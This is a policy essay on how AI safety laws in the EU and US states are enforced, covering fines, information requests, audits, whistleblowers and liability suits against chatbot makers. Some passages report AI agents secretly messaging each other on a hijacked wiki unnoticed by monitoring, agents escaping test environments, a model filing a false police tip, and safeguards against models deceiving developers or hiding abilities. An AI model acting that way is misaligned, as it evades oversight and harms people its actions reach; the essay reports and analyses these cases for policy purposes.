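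Customers leave a company that has cheated them because they expect it to cheat them again. They have less reason to leave an oil company that polluted a distant river, because they still get the same petrol. Much of the harm that AI laws are meant to prevent also falls on people other than the customers. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and the people who pay for it to write code have lost nothing. Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025 and received a D for safety, yet its revenue grew by more than a fifth that year. Most of that revenue came from advertisers, who had little reason to care about the code or the grade.

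Some safety failures do affect customers. A bank that bought a model because of its developer's testing claims would feel cheated if those claims were false. Customers who let a company's agents into their own systems might worry if the same agents had escaped from a test environment.

Even then, the size of the reputational loss is very uncertain. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion pays California's maximum fine of $1 million for a false safety claim. If the reputational loss were nine times the fine, as in the British cases, it would be $9 million, which would barely matter to the company. If it were 1.34% of the company's value, as in the fraud cases, it would be $6.7 billion, enough to deter almost any breach. The military fraud study described earlier is a reason to doubt the larger figure, because the largest contractors in it lost very little.

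Publicity has one advantage over a fine, which is that an accusation can do damage before anyone has proved it. In the earlier example of an exaggerated testing claim, the company had a 0.2 chance of paying a fine, but its chance of bad publicity was closer to 0.5 because that required only detection. Innocent companies can be harmed in the same way, since the press may report a false accusation just as prominently as a true one.

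Employees may be a more demanding audience than customers. Frontier developers compete for a few researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety and can easily find work elsewhere. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within a week the company apologised and began releasing former employees from the agreements.

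## How failures are detected and checked

A regulator can demand a developer's documents or test its models, but it has limited staff and usually needs a reason to look. That reason may come from the company itself, a worried employee, a customer, an auditor or an outsider who reads the company's documents closely. Former employees are among the few people who would know if OpenAI had skipped a safety test, but the exit agreements it dropped in 2024 discouraged them from criticising the company.

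### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation it must keep and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

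Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission's first requests for information had gone out that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably a few days late. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the safety requests covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Some providers received no request because they had already been in close talks with the Commission. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the Commission had asked for information. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies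 from more than 30 companies, and that the requests did not in themselves establish any breach.

A request works best when the AI Office knows which record should exist. In the earlier example of an exaggerated testing claim, it could ask for the outside experts' contract, the dates they worked and the model version they tested. The reply would show that they had spent two days testing an earlier version. A skipped internal review is much harder to find this way, because the AI Office would have to guess that the review was missing.

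The company also writes its own answers to the AI Office's questions. If asked whether staff reviewed the safeguards before using a model extensively, it might describe a brief meeting as a review. Asking for the dated minutes would make this harder. A false answer can bring as large a fine as the underlying breach (see the section on fines), but only if someone discovers that it is false. A failure to answer is easier to punish, though Euractiv reports that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for ignoring its questions.

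### Testing the model

The AI Office can also evaluate a model directly. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this when the information the Office has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An investigation of systemic risk may follow a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Until August 2026, the European Commission could get this kind of access only if companies agreed. In May, OpenAI offered it access to the GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose fines, had already tested Mythos directly.

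The European Commission now has much stronger formal powers. Its July 2026 regulation lets it demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including more access than the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, so the company cannot see which weaknesses they are looking for. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months.

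The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence points to an infringement. It can also reopen a case if it closed the case based on misleading information from the company, which gives companies a reason not to mislead investigators.

An evaluation produces good evidence about the model as it is now. If a company says its model refuses to help grow a dangerous pathogen, evaluators can test this by asking the model for help. They cannot tell from the answers whether the company ran its own test before release, because a developer may skip the test and still have a model that refuses, or run it properly and miss a flaw. To prove that a company skipped a test, the Commission would also need records or witnesses.

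The Act largely leaves out unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI held chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so evaluation, like withdrawal, is of little use for them.

### Complaints from firms that build on a model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may notice problems that a regulator would not. Suppose a software firm uses a general-purpose model to sort patients' letters for hospitals. If the developer changes the model's behaviour without warning, or refuses to explain its known limits, the firm will find out while doing its ordinary work.

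Firms that build general-purpose AI models into their own systems ("downstream providers") have a legal right to complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how. The firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The channel is confidential but not anonymous.

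Few firms will want to report a developer they depend on, because the developer might guess who had complained and moving to another model costs money. Customers also see a model's output and documentation but not its developer's safety records. They could report that the developer had supplied no technical information, but would rarely know that it had skipped a test for biological weapons risks.

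Members of the public have no equivalent channel. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it covers AI systems and excludes breaches of the Act's main duties for general-purpose models. A charity that spots such a breach can still write to the AI Office or tell a journalist, but it has no formal complaint procedure to use.

### Incidents that developers miss

A regulator can learn from an incident report about a failure it would never have suspected, as long as the developer knows about the failure and the law requires a report.

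In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts over two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the messages, which OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it.

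OpenAI then filed an incident report with the European Commission, which refused to say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires for serious incidents. It is also unclear whether any deadline applied. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to people, property or the environment, and nobody has shown that the wiki messages did measurable harm. The Next Web argues that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without triggering a reporting deadline.

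An incident in Philadelphia shows that a developer can be slow to learn what its own model has done. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic publicly disclosed the incident in October, in a wider report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

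The police had the tip but no reason to think that an AI model had written it. Anthropic should have had records of the model's actions but had not noticed this one. A regulator therefore could not have relied on either of them to report the incident in July. The state laws would not have required a report anyway, because nobody was hurt. Even if they had, California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for an incident the developer doesn't notice.

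Legislators could require developers to look for failures. The EU already requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and report serious incidents, and the states require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents. If a developer commits in its framework to searching AI agents' activity logs every week, an enforcer can check whether it did, even if the searches found nothing.

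### Why a bigger fine can mean fewer reports

Fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own offences, as the law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring employees prevents some offences, but it also uncovers others and creates evidence of them. If a company must pay for every offence that the authorities learn about, a larger fine can lead it to monitor less.

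Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search its logs for intrusions by its own agents. If it does not search, the state has a 5% chance of finding and punishing a breach. If it searches and records what it finds, the chance rises to 40%. Searching therefore adds $350,000 to the expected penalty if the fine is $1 million, and $35 million if the fine is $100 million. The larger increase may lead the company's lawyers to question whether the search is necessary.

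*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes lower fines for offenders who report themselves. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%. Someone who keeps quiet will pay $100 on average. If the law charges slightly less than $100 to anyone who comes forward, offenders will report, and the offence will still cost them almost as much as before. The state no longer has to search for those who have reported, and they no longer risk a much larger fine.

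The economist Robert Innes later added that early reports allow someone to repair the damage. For AI, this may be the greatest benefit of early reporting, since a developer that reports a stolen model on the first day gives other companies time to defend themselves.

In the earlier example, a company gains $20 million from skipping a test and faces an $83 million fine with a combined chance of 0.24. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the penalty after a voluntary report should be just under $20 million. If the penalty were waived entirely, the company could skip the test, release its model a month early, report the breach and keep the whole gain.

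The scheme also depends on the company believing that it might be caught. If the same company thinks the chance is only 0.05, keeping quiet has an expected cost of about $4 million, so it will not pay nearly $20 million to confess. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found evidence for this in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). American facilities covered by environmental law were more likely to report their own violations when regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

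The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy reduces fines for companies that report and fix their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own regular audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If it meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, that part is cut by 75%. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

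The AI laws offer much less.

| Rule | What a company gains by reporting its own breach |
|---|---|
| US environmental audit policy | Up to the whole punitive part of the fine, but not the money saved by the breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (AI systems) | Authorities must consider whether the company reported the breach, with no fixed discount |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | No express credit, though commitments under a code of practice can count |
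| California, New York and Illinois | No express discount, but the state keeps incident reports out of public records |

Confidentiality spares a company some of the bad publicity from reporting an incident, but hiding the incident may still carry a lower expected penalty. For example, a Californian developer might lose control of a model, which injures someone, and then find in an internal inquiry that its team had skipped a safeguard promised in its framework. If the developer reports the incident, it may reveal the skipped safeguard, and it faces perhaps a 50% chance of a $1 million penalty, which is an expected penalty of $500,000. If it hides the incident, it commits a second violation and risks $2 million, but the chance of discovery may be only 10%, which makes the expected penalty $200,000.

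California could reverse the comparison by lowering the maximum penalty to, say, $100,000 for breaches that a developer reports first. It could keep or raise the full penalty for developers that don't report.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal a breach that the company has decided to hide. In the earlier example of the skipped internal review, the people on the late team know what happened, and an email from any one of them could raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to nearly 1.

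Illinois protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation of its act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. But Latham & Watkins note that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a deleted test result might have to rely on general employment law.

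The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can use to report breaches anonymously. Anonymity may not protect them for long, though. If only six people knew that a review was skipped and the AI Office asks for its minutes, the company will suspect those six.

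None of these laws pays whistleblowers, although there is good evidence that paying them helps. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission and at least as many as any other group. In health care, where the False Claims Act often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

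Offering whistleblowers a share of the penalty would do little to encourage reporting under current state AI laws. Twenty per cent of California's maximum fine is $200,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a few months and would not make up for a damaged career. A share of an EU fine could be worth millions, but it would also attract weak or dishonest claims that the AI Office would have to sift.

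Whistleblowers cannot report what nobody in the company has noticed, such as the Philadelphia tip in July. They are most useful for deliberate breaches, which a company will not report itself.

### Auditors in Illinois and Gujarat

Auditors must check for failures even when no one has complained. From 2028, the Illinois law requires every large frontier developer it covers to hire an auditor each year to assess whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report.

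The developer chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, Illinois bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to please the client. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the AI expertise and the independence required, so a developer might keep the same auditor for years.

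The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a large experiment there that tested what happens when companies no longer choose their auditors.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a two-year trial. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

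Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the plants to which the researchers had assigned them.

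Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The plants had expected the regulator to act on the more honest reports. Gujarat later began assigning auditors at random across the state.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported roughly one in eight of the chimney violations that existed. If AI auditors were as reluctant to report, Illinois would gain little from its rule. For example, if an honest auditor had a 50% chance of finding and reporting a skipped internal review, an auditor this reluctant would have about a 6% chance.

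That comparison may be too harsh. The Gujarat auditors worked for low fees on reports that few people read, while Illinois will make developers publish their audit reports, and the few auditors of famous AI companies will have reputations to protect. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effects of random assignment and repeat checks.

Repeat checks are also harder to apply to AI than to chimney emissions, which an engineer can measure again a week later and compare with the first reading. A second auditor asked whether a developer "substantially complied" may reach a different judgement from the first. The state could still repeat checks that have a definite answer, such as whether a dated test result exists or what score the stored model gets on a rerun of the test.

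Illinois could copy the rest of the reform at little cost. Developers will already pay the state emergency agency a share of its costs, so the agency could collect the audit fee the same way and draw the auditor from an approved list. The EU is closer to this system, because the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate models and may keep a standing list of them. But it appoints them only when it decides to evaluate a model, so a provider with a good public image might never be evaluated.

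### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can also check whether a company's published documents agree with each other. The first public test of California's SB 53 began this way in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared OpenAI's safety framework with what the company had published about a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "which requires additional safeguards". The safeguards it lists include training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These protect against users who want to misuse the model.

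The Midas Project's allegation concerned a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that the framework also required these safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI violated SB 53.

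OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had explained that the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. But it also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

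The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one fell short. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the case "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write and change their own plans and requires only that they follow those plans and be honest about them.

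The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation and has announced no penalty under SB 53 over the model. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use.

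Everyone agreed on which model it was, who had released it and how OpenAI had classified it, but these facts did not settle the case. To win in court, the state would first have to persuade a judge that the framework required the safeguards even for a model without long-range autonomy. If it lost that argument, it would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself could not measure reliably. It would also need internal records to show which safeguards had been missing.

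OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests, judged the results and published its reading of the rule alongside the model. It is uncertain how a court would interpret a company's own framework when it is enforced by a civil penalty, because it resembles both a contract and a penalty law. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state, but they tend to read an ambiguous penalty law in favour of the accused, which would favour the company.

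OpenAI was free to amend its framework, so it could easily have removed the ambiguity by adding the autonomy condition before the release. Calvin made much the same complaint. A useful rule might bar developers from relying on interpretations they had not published before a model's release. Regulators could also ask for clarification when a developer first publishes a framework, before either side has a financial stake in the answer.

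The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published enough detail for outsiders to compare its framework with its safety report. A developer with a shorter framework and a vaguer report would have been much harder to check. If watchdogs embarrass only the companies that disclose the most, other companies will learn to disclose less, so legislators need to set a minimum level of detail.

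### Who follows up

Someone has to read the documents that each of these channels produces. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

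Suppose that checking one company's reply to an information request takes four people one month. Thirty replies would take 120 person-months, or three months for all 40 safety staff, who would also have incident reports, frameworks and new models to examine. The Commission is building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and these will need specialists whom developers also want to hire.

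State agencies may lack the expertise to judge what developers tell them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Its officials may not notice when a developer's account of a model's behaviour leaves out something important. New York and Illinois will charge large developers fees, which those states can use to pay for expertise as the industry grows.

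Even a small number of expert inspectors can find many problems when they have access to a company's internal workings. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools with their consent and made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Job applicants could hardly have discovered either practice themselves.

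Extra inspections may achieve little if they are poorly targeted. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the team that studied auditors in Gujarat, reports an experiment that doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspections that the regulator targeted at plants it already suspected reduced pollution about three times as much as random ones would have, even though its information about the plants was poor. The AI Office would probably gain more from having a few people follow up employees' reports and search developers' test logs than from having the same number read every published framework.

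## When harm cannot be traced to one developer

An inspector who has read every log and document may still be unable to show that a model caused an injury. Before awarding compensation, a court normally asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm without the defendant's conduct, and with AI there is often no good way to tell. State attorneys general have faced this problem since January 2026, when Kentucky brought the first chatbot harm case by a state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). They have mostly sued over what the companies did and said, because those claims depend less on proving what caused a particular injury.

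### Who shaped the answer

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that assesses symptoms. One company trained the model, another fine-tuned it on medical texts, and the clinic added an instruction to keep replies short. A patient leaves out one of her symptoms. The chatbot tells her to rest, and she suffers a stroke that earlier treatment would have prevented. The developer can blame the fine-tuning, the fine-tuner can blame the clinic's instruction, and the clinic can blame the model or the patient. Each may be partly right, and the law accepts that a harm can have several causes. But the patient's lawyers must show what each company contributed, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

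A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a study in which two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to an AI system in very similar words. The system told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. If an expert repeats a patient's question once and gets a good answer, that is therefore only weak evidence of what the patient was told. Jacobs writes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in test of who is liable* that regulators are starting to test whether this unpredictability should shield companies from blame or push them towards stronger safeguards.

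An expert learns much more by repeating the question many times. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad advice in 80 of 1,000 runs, but in only 30 once the expert removes the clinic's instruction. The instruction then accounts for 50 of every 80 bad answers, or about 63%, so the chatbot probably would not have given the bad advice without it. The expert needs the same model version, settings and conversation to run this test. If the developer has retired the model, or the clinic kept no record of its instruction, nobody can run it.

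Companies often delete conversations, and many users want them to. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Misuse of open models leaves the least evidence. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computer, where the developer never sees the conversations. They can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so whoever does it will rarely have a provider's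 duties.

### Fourteen cases where there used to be ten

Some harms can be detected only in statistics. Suppose a region has 10 serious accidental poisonings a year, and the number rises to 14 after a chatbot that gives careless advice about household chemicals becomes popular. If nothing else has changed, the chatbot accounts for 4 of the 14 cases, or about 29%, but nobody can tell which 4.

Courts usually require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Each of the 14 victims can show only a 29% probability that the developer's model caused their poisoning, so they all lose, and the developer pays nothing for the four poisonings it caused. If there were 21 poisonings, the model would account for 11 of them, or about 52%. Every victim could then win, and the developer would pay for all 21, including the ten that would have happened anyway. The table assumes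 that each poisoning costs $1 million.

| Cases a year | Caused by the model | Model's share | Damages if "more likely than not" decides | Damages in proportion to the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 14 | 4 | 29% | $0 | $4 million |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | $0 | $10 million |
| 21 | 11 | 52% | $21 million | $11 million |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | $30 million | $20 million |

This rule gives the developer strange incentives. At 14 cases, preventing all four extra poisonings would save it nothing in damages. At 21 cases, preventing one would save it $21 million, because a share of exactly half isn't enough for a victim to win. American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

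Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, studied this problem with cases such as a lung cancer that X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant might have caused. He found that a threshold such as 50% can distort behaviour when a company's probability of having caused the harm is consistently above or below it. A company always below the threshold pays too little and takes too little care, and one always above it pays too much. The remedy is to make the company pay each victim in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the example, each of the 14 victims would receive 29% of their loss, and the developer would pay $4 million in total, which equals the harm it did.

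Under proportional liability, the developer pays the right total, but much of it goes to people it did not harm. The four victims the model harmed get only 29% of what they lost, and the other ten are compensated for harm the developer did not cause. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), Britain's highest court held that an employer who had exposed a worker to asbestos was liable only for its share of the risk. Workers whose other employers had gone out of business would have received only part of their compensation. Within three months, Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, the cancer in that case.

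Proportional liability also needs a reliable baseline. If the true average is ten poisonings a year, chance alone will produce 14 or more in about one year in seven. A court could be far more confident with ten years of data, because chance would almost never produce 140 cases when 100 were expected, but by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

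Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that it was the first state to do so. The most prominent of the many incidents listed in the suit is a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. The state alleges that ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about his weapon and about when the student union was busiest.

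This case lacks several of the usual obstacles to tracing harm. Prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's chat logs, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General, and one company had both trained the model and run the chatbot. But nobody can test whether he would still have attacked without ChatGPT.

OpenAI has set out its defence mainly in the lawsuits that victims and their families brought separately. Its spokesman told WGCU that ChatGPT gave factual answers that people could find in public sources, which implies that the gunman did not need it. OpenAI also argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that ChatGPT is not a product, so the law on defective products does not apply (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party'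 Crime*). The families amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Florida has organised its suit against OpenAI so that it could win even if it fails to prove causation. Four of its ten claims rely on the state's consumer protection law. To prove deception, Florida must show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, but it need not show that the statements led to a shooting. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

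Four other claims do depend on causation: negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Florida asserts causation in about a sentence for each, alleging for example that OpenAI's carelessness was "a substantial factor" in the harm. It will need much more at trial. The last two claims are fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and for the nuisance claim the state relies on harm to the health and safety of the whole community.

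In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and to cut minors off from ChatGPT. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, the state cited OpenAI's own security disclosures and Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. Because such an order concerns future danger, the state can ask for it without establishing who caused which past injury.

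### Eight more states and a bankrupt defendant

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states used the same lawyers and large identical passages but filed in separate courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa also brings a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the suits allege OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Nine state courts will now consider similar claims, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

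The states also argue that the dangers to teenagers were foreseeable, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August, but the states say this does not prove the chatbot is safe now.

Claims like these can be worth a lot of money even if no court decides which children a product harmed. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety. Settlements do not establish causation, but companies are willing to pay large sums to avoid a trial.

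Families who sue over a death cannot avoid the problem this way. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use", according to TechSpot. His father told CBS News that Adam mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times in seven months and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times (*California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*).

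Both sides rely on the same chat history, which records every message but cannot show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI's evidence about his earlier history concerns the baseline, the "ten cases" in the example. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, by contrast, say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family conflict, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Ruling out other causes brings the baseline close to zero and makes the chatbot the more likely explanation.

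The "more likely than not" rule may therefore protect developers most where they do the most harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of deaths from 100 to 150 among a million vulnerable users, and from one to three among a million other users. It causes a third of the deaths in the vulnerable group and two-thirds in the other. If courts had only these figures, the developer would pay for all three deaths in the other group and nothing for the 50 extra deaths among vulnerable users.

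Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, an app for talking to customisable chatbot characters, includes no claims that depend on a particular death. Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* lists five claims, which concern unfair practices, children's data, the state's data protection act, privacy and unjust enrichment. In October the state published previously redacted examples of chatbots encouraging self-harm. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* noted that it was unclear what had led to those conversations, which would matter if, for instance, investigators had provoked them.

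Pennsylvania's suit against the same company, over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, needs even less proof (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026)). The state asked a court to stop the conduct, and it does not have to find a patient who took bad advice.

Even a state that wins may collect little if the developer is bankrupt, as Character.AI now is. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general have asked that any sale of the business protect children and users' data. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders, but told reporters it had played no role in developing the company's products. In January 2026 both companies settled a suit by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old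 who had died by suicide, so the court never decided how to divide responsibility between them.

### Records and presumptions

Legislators can make causation easier to prove by requiring companies to keep evidence. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log their operation automatically, and companies will have to keep those logs for at least six months. The Act does not require similar logging of how people use a general-purpose model.

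Without a legal duty to keep records, a company may gain by deleting them. American federal courts can let a jury assume that missing electronic records would have harmed the company's case, but only if the company destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes conversations after a month, before anyone threatens to sue, is unlikely to be penalized this way. If a statute required the records, a judge could hold their absence against the company whatever its motive.

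Keeping every conversation would also expose people's medical worries and private confessions to hackers and investigators. A narrower duty could require records of only the model version, the settings and the deployer's instructions, which contain little personal information. A patient who had saved her own conversation could then have an expert rerun it. This duty would not help with downloaded models, because people who misuse them won't keep records.

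A presumption makes the company disprove something that the victim cannot prove. The European Commission proposed one in its AI Liability Directive of September 2022. A victim would have had to show that the company was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output. In the clinic case, the patient might prove that the fine-tuner had skipped a legally required test, and the fine-tuner would then have to show that the test would have made no difference. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

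The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains similar presumptions and covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

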